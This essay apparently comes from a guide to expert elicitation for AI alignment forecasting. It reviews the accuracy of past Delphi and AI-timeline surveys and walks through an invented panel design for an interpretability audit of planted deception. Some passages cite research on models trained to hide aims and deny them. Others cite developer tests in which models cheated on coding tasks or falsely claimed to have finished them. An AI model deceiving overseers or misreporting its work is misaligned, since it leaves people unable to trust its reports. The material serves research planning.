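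### What an alignment survey could copy

The best feature of the series is that outsiders can check its results. Mosca and Piani print the exact question and the number of experts who chose each answer, so anyone can recalculate the averages or try another method. These checks matter because evolutionQ sells protection against quantum computers and gains if readers think the threat is near, an interest the report declares on its contents page. Publishing the counts makes it harder for that interest to skew the averages, but the organisers still choose whom to invite and which figure to put first. An alignment survey should also publish its counts, and its organiser should have no stake in any research agenda.

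The form takes less than half an hour, which is short enough for busy people, and some respondents may answer only the main question, by email. The reports list the respondents by name but give the main results as totals. An alignment survey could do the same with a panel of thirty or more, but not with one of fifteen.

Mosca and Piani also ask why success might take more than 30 years, or never come. Respondents rate the likelihood of several obstacles, such as unknown physics or a machine that is too hard to scale up. One expert capped their estimate at 50%, expecting that within 20 to 25 years someone will have either built the machine or found out what prevents it. An interpretability survey could ask about its own obstacles, such as faithful explanations becoming too complicated for people to use.

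### What it should change

The quantum survey form has no option for "never". Four of the 32 experts in 2024 put the chance of success within 30 years at about 50% or lower, and the totals don't show whether they expected success later or never. An alignment form should begin with the chance that anyone ever succeeds, like the sample questions earlier.

Respondents should give exact percentages, because the survey's uneven ranges are least precise between 5% and 70%, where many funding decisions fall. An answer of "unlikely" wouldn't tell a funder with a 25% threshold whether the estimate was above or below it.

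The survey should ask about fixed calendar years. If it asks every year about the end of 2030, 2035 and 2045, readers can compare the answers directly to see whether opinion has moved. When one of these years passes, the organisers can add a later one.

Keeping the panel stable takes more work. Some of the quantum experts declined because of their employer's policy, and they may be the people who know most about unpublished results. The 2024 panel included respondents from China, but the 2025 panel had none, even though its members saw China as the most likely challenger to North America. Organisers of an alignment survey should set aside places for staff at the leading AI companies and replace panel members who leave with similar people. They should also compare the last answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed, as they would between the rounds of a Delphi survey.

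A year is a long time between surveys in AI, so after a major result the organisers could email the same experts the main question and publish the new answers within a couple of weeks. When the question becomes outdated, they should add a new one and keep the old one for at least two editions so that readers can link the two series.

The question should also require public proof. Mosca and Piani ask when somebody will build the machine, which a government could do in secret. Most of the 22 experts who commented on covert research in 2025 thought it could shift the date by two years or more. An AI company could likewise solve an alignment problem internally without announcing it, which is a reason to keep the outside judges and publication deadline of the audit for planted goals.

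Questions about nearer milestones need more careful wording than the quantum survey first used. In 2021 Mosca and Piani asked when researchers would achieve a single "scalable" logical qubit, and some experts objected that the term made little sense. The next year they let each expert choose a milestone and estimate when it would be reached, which ended the objections but produced dates for many different events. An alignment survey could collect suggested milestones in one round, then ask everyone to date the same two or three in the next.

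## How accurate elicited research dates have been

Most of the dates that experts have given for fusion plants and code-breaking quantum computers are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. Few people go back to check forecasts whose dates have passed. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the funder Open Philanthropy describes collecting old forecasting exercises to score, then deciding that the results wouldn't justify the effort. Checks by others have found that experts often gave dates that were decades too early, but that in recent AI research their dates have tended to be too late.

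### RAND's panels of 1964

Most of the dates forecast in RAND's 1964 Delphi study have passed. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people returned each one.

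The science panel first named inventions that the world needed and could achieve within 50 years. Each panellist then spread their probability for each invention over a series of periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year in which each person's cumulative probability reached 50%. They published the median of those years and the range that held the middle half of them. That range shows how much the panellists disagreed, not how unsure each one was.

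| Forecast | Median | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969 |
| Controlled thermonuclear (fusion) power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not by October 2026 |
| A machine that can answer a standard IQ test and score above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not by October 2026 |
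| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not by October 2026 |

The panel's fusion forecast was badly wrong, even allowing for its typical uncertainty. Gordon and Helmer found that the forecast wait for a 90% chance was typically 1.8 times the wait for a 50% chance. The median forecast for fusion was 22 years away, so a panellist with typical confidence would have been 90% sure of it by about 2004. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* looks back at the magazine's 1968 article, which made the same mistake by predicting fusion power within 30 years.

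The space panel did very well on events that already had a budget and a schedule. It forecast the first manned Moon landing between 1968 and 1970, and it happened in 1969. Gordon and Helmer thought the panellists agreed so closely about the next 15 years because they were working to a firm timetable. Forecasts beyond that timetable failed. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the panels' answers included a permanent lunar base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000.

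Funding probably explains much of that failure. The weapons panel gave two dates for each system, one assuming that development continued as it was and one assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the systems, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. If the space panel assumed that spending would stay at Apollo levels, its engineering judgment may have been sound even though its budget forecast was wrong. The dates would still have misled a funder who relied on them.

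The rounds of feedback made the panellists' answers more alike, but not always more accurate. On questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the range covered by the middle half of answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its earlier width. In the case of the IQ-test machine, at least a quarter of the panel first said that a machine with that kind of intelligence would never exist. After Gordon and Helmer reworded the item around IQ tests, the middle half of answers ran from 1985 to 2025, which includes the years when language models began to answer such tests. They then clarified what it meant for a machine to "comprehend" a test, and the range shrank to 1984–2000, which excludes those years. Some of this change may have come from the clarification rather than the feedback. Even so, a reader in 1964 would have trusted the narrower range more.

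Not every error was optimistic. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion. The panel's median forecast did not reach 8 billion until 2100, but the population was already 7.8 billion in 2020, according to RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020). Extrapolating past growth had given higher figures than the panel's, but the panellists expected birth control to slow growth.

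### What later checks found

Bauman's article is an informal list of hits and misses, and she ignores the date in counting some of the hits. She counts automated translators as a success, though the science panel expected them in the early 1970s and useful ones took decades longer. She also counts oral contraception, which had already been on sale in the United States since 1960. The panel gave a median of 1970, so it must have had something cheaper or more effective in mind, and nobody can now say what would have qualified.

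Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, is much more favourable. He cites a 1970 study by Robert Ament, which compared the 1964 forecasts with a 1969 Delphi. According to Helmer, a check on earlier Delphi forecasts found that about 60% of events given, "say", a 60% chance of happening by the time of the check had happened. But Helmer had helped to run the 1964 study, and the 60% reads more like an illustration than a result. In 1970, only six years of the 1964 forecasts could be tested, and the median date for fusion was still 16 years away. Good calibration at that point would not show that the longer-range forecasts were accurate.

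Other checks from the same era were less favorable. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* reports that when researchers took a 1969 Delphi back to its contributors, the forecasts had proved over-optimistic and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations they expected by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight reviewers to judge the list, and they found that fewer than half had occurred in time. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought his method reasonable enough that scoring the list again would add little. Kahn and Wiener drew on their think tank's own work and did not poll a panel, so this result is about expert forecasting in general rather than Delphi.

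Fye et al. (2013) tested whether the accuracy of technological forecasts depended on the method or on eight other attributes. Only two attributes were statistically significant. Forecasts of nearer events were more accurate, and quantitative methods such as extending a trend did better than qualitative ones. Yet methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye et al. conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. The clinical-trial investigators were also better at predicting whether than when. This is a problem for an alignment panel asked for dates, because alignment research has no trend for quantitative methods to extend.

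Fye et al. also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it, whereas the RAND panels and the 1969 Delphi were optimistic. Open Philanthropy commissioned the same team to study longer-range forecasts. Mullins, of the research company Bryce Space and Technology, set out to verify at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years in advance, including some on economics and population. Open Philanthropy found it difficult to learn from the results, partly because old forecasts are hard to score.

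### Why old dates are hard to score

Many old questions were too vague to score reliably. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of theirs were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that develops gradually. One item was the widespread and socially accepted use of drugs to change people's personalities, for which the panel's median moved from 2050 to 1983 over three rounds. Someone scoring it today could count antidepressants and mark it as a success, or decide that antidepressants treat an illness without changing a personality and mark it as a failure. Open Philanthropy points out that turning a loose expectation into a precise forecast takes skill and effort, so forecasters often leave their forecasts imprecise and accept that nobody may be able to judge them later.

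Forecasters can be generous when they score their own forecasts. In *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), a futurist scores 107 forecasts for 2025 that his team had made about 15 years earlier. The top mark on his five-point scale is for things "already happening", and the next is for things "coming soon", meaning closer to 2009 than to 2025. A forecast could therefore earn the second-best mark before the event had happened.

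Measuring errors only for events that have happened is misleading. Suppose that in 1980 a panel predicted that ten inventions would all arrive in 2000, and someone checks in 2010. Four have arrived, in 1995, 1998, 2003 and 2006. On average they were half a year late, so the panel looks very accurate. The other six are already at least ten years late, and including them raises the average delay to at least 6.2 years. That average will keep growing until the last of the six arrives, if it ever does. The median is easier to report, because more than half of the inventions are at least ten years late whatever happens next. An analyst who leaves out the inventions that haven't arrived could easily find that forecasts err equally in both directions when most of them were too early.

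The list of questions also leaves things out. Gordon and Helmer accepted that their study could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. They dropped some questions on which the panellists disagreed widely, so the published forecasts probably cover the easier questions.

A forecast can also change the outcome, as one of the RAND panellists objected. In reply, Gordon and Helmer let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is *x*. An announcement is consistent if *f*(*x*) = *x*, and they showed that at least one such value always exists. Suppose that a pessimistic forecast for an alignment agenda attracts funding, so that *f*(*x*) = 0.6 − 0.5*x*. Announcing a 10% chance of success would raise the true chance to 55%, and only an announcement of 40% would be correct. If the panel announces 10% and the agenda succeeds, the panel's score will suffer, even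 though its forecast may have helped cause the success.

Finally, scoring takes a long time. *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) revisited forecasts that 50 licensed professionals had made in 1987 about 31 possible developments. A similar 30-year review of an alignment panel held this year would not be possible until 2056.

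### Dates for human-level AI

AI researchers have been giving dates for human-level AI for more than 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collects several early polls, including one from 1972 in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. The paper gives the answers as percentages, but these add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 18 people expected it within 20 years, 19 more within 50 years and 25 later than that. The 18 who expected it by 1992 were wrong.

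By 2006 expectations had changed. At a conference to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said never, and another fifty said it would take more than 50 years.

Pessimistic forecasts for narrower skills have proved too late. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave dates for several milestones. They gave an even chance that an AI would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, but language models were passing much harder exams by 2023. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on building human-level AI, so an organiser might have expected their dates to be too early.

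Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked respondents for the years by which they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it exists.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
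| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The headline date of 2040 depends heavily on who answered. The general-intelligence group supplied 42% of the replies and was the only group whose median was earlier than 2048. Müller and Bostrom also left out answers of "never", which made up 4% of answers for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date.

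Only the 10% dates have passed, and they are weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts were. No AI could do most human professions in 2022, but an event given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. That outcome was 90% likely under a 10% forecast and 50% likely under a 50% forecast for the same year, so it favours the 10% forecast by less than two to one.

Müller and Bostrom cite a 2014 review by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the claim that AI predictions are often inaccurate, and add that the predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away no matter when people are asked. The overall median in their own survey was about 27 years away. This pattern has weakened, since the forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues. Even good forecasts from 2022 could have needed revising after a surprising year, but so large a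 change suggests that many researchers had underestimated the pace of progress.

### AI forecasts that can be checked sooner

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked questions about recent AI research with much closer dates. One, described earlier, is about the length of software task that AI could complete by the end of 2026. The expert panel answered it between 20 April and 11 May, and the median expert expected a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4. According to the institute, on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast of 3 hours. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by December had happened within 18 days of the survey opening.

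Strictly, the experts haven't been wrong yet. If no better model had appeared for the rest of the year, their forecast would have been nearly perfect. The new model was also a single large step, and AI progress often comes in steps as companies release models. Some experts may have answered after 8 May, in which case their forecasts already took the model into account. But experts who expected 3.4 hours in December would very likely have been surprised by 3.1 hours in early May.

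The institute also repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will matter by 2040, using a ten-point scale that places credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of respondents changed their answer by no more than a point. Several more small increases would suggest that the forecasts lag behind events, because a well-calibrated group shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its next revision.

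*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made short-, medium- and long-run forecasts of threats to humanity, including AI. The organisers wanted to know whether accuracy on the short-run questions correlates with particular views on the long-run ones, and the first questions have now resolved. Even a strong correlation would not show that those long-run views are right.

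Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few forecasts of AGI timelines have resolved to measure calibration. The same is true of alignment, where fewer forecasts have been made.

### Which record fits alignment

If an organiser corrects a panel's date using the error in a past forecast, the result depends heavily on which forecast they choose. The 1964 panel expected fusion in 22 years, and after 62 years it hasn't arrived, so the wait is at least 2.8 times as long as forecast. The 2009 conference participants expected AI to pass the school exam in 21 years, and it took at most 14. If an alignment panel's median is ten years away, correcting it by the fusion record gives at least 28 years, while correcting it by the exam record gives less than seven.

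Alignment forecasts may turn out like fusion forecasts because interpretability researchers are aiming at something nobody has done, and most panellists will have chosen to work on the problem, as the fusion researchers did. They may instead turn out like AI forecasts because alignment experiments run on computers and take days, while a fusion experiment can take decades to build. Funding is also arriving quickly, and AI systems are starting to do some of the work. Researchers who underestimated how fast AI would improve may be underestimating how much it will help them.

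Forecasts for the same technology can be too early at one time and too late at another. Researchers in 1964 thought that machine translation was less than ten years away and that machines would soon pass IQ tests, and they were decades too early. Later researchers gave dates for similar skills that were too late. In between, researchers had found a method that kept improving with more data and computing power, which may explain the change. The Moon landing fits this explanation, since by 1964 engineers knew broadly how to do it and had the money. So does fusion, where the remaining obstacles include materials and fuel supply that nobody has yet proved in a working plant. These cases are few, and it is easy to find a pattern after the fact.

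If the explanation is right, the underlying disagreement among alignment researchers is about whether the method that will work already exists. Jan Leike's optimism would make alignment resemble the AI cases, while Evan Hubinger's warning that the hardest problems are still to come would make it closer to fusion. The track record can't settle this, because both men could accept all of it and still disagree about which part applies to alignment.

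Whether the dates are too early or too late may also depend on the criterion. Anthropic made fast progress against blackmail by its models, but no one has shown comparably steady progress on finding a model's hidden goals. An organiser could ask each panellist whether a method that would pass the audit already exists in outline, and report the two groups' dates separately. Panellists who say yes are more likely to give dates that are too late, and those who say no are more likely to give dates that are too early.

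## A worked elicitation for one agenda, from question to report

The following example takes one exercise from criterion to published report. A funder wants to know whether interpretability will be able to detect deception in leading AI models before very capable AI arrives. The first question on the form is whether a method that would pass the test already exists in outline. The panel, its answers, the costs and the arrival dates are invented for illustration, and only the figures credited to published work are real.

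### The criterion

The form restates the funder's question as a test with a stated error rate. A developer makes 100 copies of the most capable model it sells to the public. It trains 40 of them to pursue a hidden aim and deny it when asked, and gives the other 60 similar training without a hidden aim. An outside team studies the copies' internal activity but cannot see their training data or the text they write, and is not told how many are deceptive. The team passes if it flags at least 32 of the 40 and none of the 60. The form also names the five developers whose models count and the three independent judges, for the reasons given under "Defining 'solved'".

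The test needs many honest copies to establish a low error rate. In the ten-copy audit described earlier, about five copies are honest, and a method that wrongly flags 5% of honest copies would still have a 77% chance of flagging none of the five. With 60 honest copies, that chance falls to about 5%. However, a method that wrongly flags just 1% would still fail the 60-copy test nearly half the time, by flagging at least one. Panellists need to know how strict the test is, since a stricter test makes their dates later.

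A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that checks whether a model has been maliciously retrained. With its full set of tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the tampered models when it was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones, but only 6.2% when it was allowed no false alarms.

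The form must also specify how the developer plants the deception. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty in world politics. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access, given ten guesses per attempt, named the right behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did worse than that. They helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and hardly at all with those that had learned it from example conversations.

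A developer could therefore make the audit easy by choosing a convenient training method. To prevent this, the form requires half of the deceptive copies to be trained on example conversations, and all of them to have extra training against confessing. All 56 models had something to hide, so this research did not measure false alarms, and a panellist who starts from 58% would overestimate how close the field is.

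Passing may also matter less than the funder hopes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. The form has a separate question about this.

### The panel and the form

The organisers want sixteen complete sets of answers. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) aims for 10 to 20 participants and expects only small gains beyond 6 to 12. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) suggests eight as a rule of thumb. Sixteen leaves about eight on each side if the panel splits roughly in half. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 79% of the experts finished all three rounds, so the organisers recruit twenty.

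Of the sixteen who finish, four work on interpretability now and two used to. Four work on other alignment agendas, three have published criticisms of interpretability, and three are experienced forecasters from outside the field. "Choosing the panel" explains this mix. The main form has seven questions.

1. Does a method that would pass this test already exist in outline?
2. What is the chance that a team will ever pass? Divide the rest between the problem being too hard, events overtaking the agenda and a catastrophe ending the research.
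3. Suppose that a team does pass. By what dates would you give a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance that it has done so?
4. What is the chance that a team passes by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035?
5. What is the chance that, by each of those dates, an AI system has trained a more capable successor without human involvement?
6. Suppose that AI first reaches that milestone in December 2028. What is the chance that a team has already passed? What if it is December 2030, or December 2035?
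7. If a team passes, what is the chance that its method would also catch deception that nobody had planted?

The third and fourth questions cover the same topic in both formats, so the organisers can show each expert any contradiction between their answers. Each expert gives 17 numbers in all, a modest total compared with the study described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which needed 50 estimates from each expert for a single risk model, with reasons for each.

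The panel also answers the sixteen seed questions under "Scoring experts". Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, argue that seed questions should have the same format as the real ones, so the experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for both. Hanea and Nane consider predictions within the experts' own field the best seed questions. For example, one question could ask how many of 40 planted behaviours an existing tool will find in a model that the organisers test after the first answers are in.

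### Rounds, timetable and cost

The exercise uses the IDEA protocol online. Two specialists from outside the panel first test the form, and the judges apply the criterion to published results to see whether they agree with each other.

| Weeks | What happens | Hours per panellist |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Organisers write and test the form, then recruit the panel | – |
| 6 | Opening call, with practice questions | 1.5 |
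| 7–9 | First answers, given privately with written reasons, and seed questions | 3.5 |
| 10 | Panellists read the evidence and one another's anonymous answers | 1 |
| 11 | Discussion with a facilitator | 2 |
| 12–13 | Second answers, given privately | 1 |
| 14–16 | Panellists check their own curves, and the organisers publish | 0.5 |

Experts can anchor on background figures, so Hemming and colleagues recommend sending the evidence only after the experts have given their first answers. The organisers therefore send only the criterion and definitions at the start. They also keep the seed answers out of the evidence pack. After the discussion they circulate a written summary, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests, so that a panellist who missed part of the call can still use what was discussed.

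Sixteen panellists at nine and a half hours each make 152 hours. Four people who leave after their first answers add 20 hours, the two testers 6 and the three judges 12, for a total of 190 hours. At $300 an hour, that costs $57,000, excluding staff time and any experiments for the seed questions. The earlier estimate of $22,500 for an IDEA exercise didn't include seed questions or the questions about AI's arrival.

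### The chance of success in time

Eight panellists, the proponents, say that a method already exists in outline, and the other eight, the sceptics, say it doesn't. One expert in each group is badly overconfident on the seed questions, and the organisers remove both under a cut-off they chose in advance. They give the remaining fourteen equal weight.

The proponents' average chances of a pass by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035 are 25%, 60% and 85%. The sceptics' are 1%, 5% and 15%. The funder gives a 25% chance that AI will reach the milestone in the fifth question at the end of 2028, 35% at the end of 2030 and 40% at the end of 2035. To estimate the chance that the method will be ready in time, she multiplies the probability of each arrival date by the chance of a pass by then, and adds the results.

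- Proponents: 0.25 × 25% + 0.35 × 60% + 0.40 × 85% = 6.25% + 21% + 34% ≈ 61%
- Sceptics: 0.25 × 1% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.40 × 15% = 0.25% + 1.75% + 6% = 8%
- Linear pool: the average of the two ≈ 35%

These sums assume that AI arrives on the last day of each period, which gives the researchers as much time as possible. If AI is instead equally likely to arrive at any point in a period, and the chance of success rises evenly from zero at the end of 2026, the three results fall to about 47%, 5% and 26%. Using an arrival probability for every year would fix this, but the rest of the example keeps the three dates for simplicity.

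### When AI speeds up alignment research

A more serious flaw is that multiplying assumes AI's arrival and the method's success are independent, but the AI systems that bring the milestone closer can also do alignment research. If AI arrives in 2028, interpretability researchers will probably have had much better AI assistants in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035. The proponents' 25% for 2028 averages over both cases, but only the first matters for a 2028 deadline.

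The error could be large, because the proponents' dates are compatible with any chance of success in time from 35% to 85%. The upper limit applies if every success by 2035 comes before AI does. For the lower limit, success by the end of 2030 has a probability of 60%, and AI has a 75% chance of arriving no earlier than that, so the chance of both is at least 35% (60 + 75 − 100). The sceptics' range is 1% to 15%. Its lower limit is their 1% chance of success by the end of 2028, which would be in time because AI never arrives before then in this example. The pooled figure could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 50%.

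When one uncertain quantity triggers processes that affect another, Cooke and Goossens recommend that organisers ask experts for the second quantity under each possible value of the first, and separately for the probability of each value. The fifth and sixth questions on the form follow this approach. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used a similar format, asking cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware with the help of AI models that could solve progressively harder tasks.

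To keep the example simple, every panellist agrees with the funder about when AI will arrive. The answers to the sixth question then replace the earlier figures.

| AI arrives at the end of | Probability | Proponents: by date alone | Proponents: given this arrival | Sceptics: by date alone | Sceptics: given this arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 25% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 2030 | 35% | 60% | 70% | 5% | 2% |
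| 2035 | 40% | 85% | 75% | 15% | 4% |
| **Success in time** | | **61%** | **64.5%** | **8%** | **2.6%** |

Nobody has changed their dates. The proponents give a 40% chance of success by the end of 2028 if AI arrives by then and 20% if it arrives later, for a weighted average of 25%, the same as before. They expect AI assistants to help before the milestone, so an early arrival is less of a threat than it seemed.

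The sceptics expect the help to come too late. They put success by 2035 at 34% if AI arrives in 2028, 14% if it arrives in 2030 and only 4% if it arrives in 2035. The weighted average is still 15%, but most of that comes from cases where very capable AI arrives first and then solves the problem. Multiplying counted some of these cases as successes in time.

The pooled figure is now 33.5%, close to the original 35%, because the two groups moved in opposite directions. The funder shouldn't expect this in general. She also shouldn't use the table to judge the value of a deliberate delay. In the table, arrival in 2035 means AI progress was slow, whereas a developer that held back a finished model could still use it for alignment research.

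AI assistance could also make the research look more successful than it is. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI systems trained to win human approval will make the kinds of mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice. They cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. The planted-deception audit is fairly resistant to this, because the developer knows the right answers. For an agenda with no such test, experts might unknowingly predict when people will believe the problem is solved, rather than when it will be. Organisers can ask for both dates.

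The organisers shouldn't use the seed scores to weight answers to the sixth question. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. If including the removed experts' answers to this question would change the result, the organisers should report the result with and without them.

### A one-page report

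The summary should fit on a page, with everything else in an appendix.

| Item | Entry for this exercise (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording, with the date on which the organisers fixed it |
| Conditions | $50 million a year from all sources until 2035, in 2026 dollars; 300 full-time researchers |
| Organisers | Who ran and paid for the exercise, and their interests in the answer |
| Panel | 20 recruited, 16 finished; 8 proponents, 8 sceptics; interests declared by group |
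| Chance of a pass by 2028, 2030, 2035, ever | Proponents 25%, 60%, 85%, 90%; sceptics 1%, 5%, 15%, 20% |
| Pool, by a rule chosen in advance | 13%, 32.5%, 50%, 55% |
| Chance of success before AI arrives | Proponents 64.5%, sceptics 2.6%, pool 33.5%, with the arrival probabilities |
| Change between rounds | Proponents' figure for 2030 fell from 68% to 60%; sceptics' stayed at 5% |
| Seed questions | 16 asked; one expert removed from each group; pool for 2030 without removals, 34% |
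| Main reasons | Proponents: tools already work on small models. Sceptics: they fail on models trained not to confess. |
| Best early test | A pass on a model of at most ten billion parameters by the end of 2028 |
| Data and next edition | Where to find the answers and calculations; January 2028 |

The appendix should show every panellist's second answers beside the pool, as Hemming and colleagues recommend. The report can follow Cooke and Goossens in listing the experts by name but labelling their answers "expert 1", "expert 2" and so on, so that only qualified reviewers can see who gave which. Written reasons can still identify people, so each panellist should approve their own before publication. The section "Combining estimates that disagree sharply" explains why the report should show the groups before the pool.

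### Repeating the exercise

The organisers should repeat the full exercise every January with the same criterion and target years but new seed questions. They should also announce in advance which events will trigger a shorter survey, such as a pass on the smaller model, AI reaching the milestone, or a doubling or halving of the assumed funding. Within two weeks of such an event, the panel would answer the main form again by email, which would take each member about an hour.

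The judges rule on the smaller test at the end of 2028, and the organisers compare the result with each expert's forecast. They do the same for the full audit in 2028, 2030 and 2035. If AI reaches the milestone first, the organisers should record whether a team had already passed, because this answers the question the funder asked.

### Judging someone else's survey

A reader can check most published surveys of research dates in about half an hour. Each check in the table has a warning sign visible in the report.

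| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Could a stranger settle the question? | The report gives a year for "solving" a problem but no test |
| Could experts answer "never"? | Every expert has a median date, or the chances reach 100% by the last one |
| Are the answers forecasts? | Round-numbered years from companies, with no probabilities |
| Who was on the panel? | Only people who work on the agenda, or no list of employers |
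| Who declined or left? | A single response rate for everyone, or none |
| Did the wording move the date? | The report omits the question, or paraphrases it |
| What did experts assume about money and AI? | Their reasons mention different budgets or different AI systems |
| Did discussion add information? | The range narrowed between rounds, but nobody says which fact changed their mind |
| Are the weights stable? | One or two experts received most of the weight |
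| Does the pool hide a split? | One central date, with no chart or table of individual answers |
| Is the trend real? | A rising "ten-year" chance, though the ten years end later each time or the panel has changed |
| Is a claim about "in time" sound? | The report multiplies dates by arrival odds without asking how one affects the other |

The first two signs are the most serious, because no later analysis can make up for a criterion that experts never saw or an answer they couldn't give. Readers can often correct a poor choice of weights or pool if the organisers have published the individual answers.
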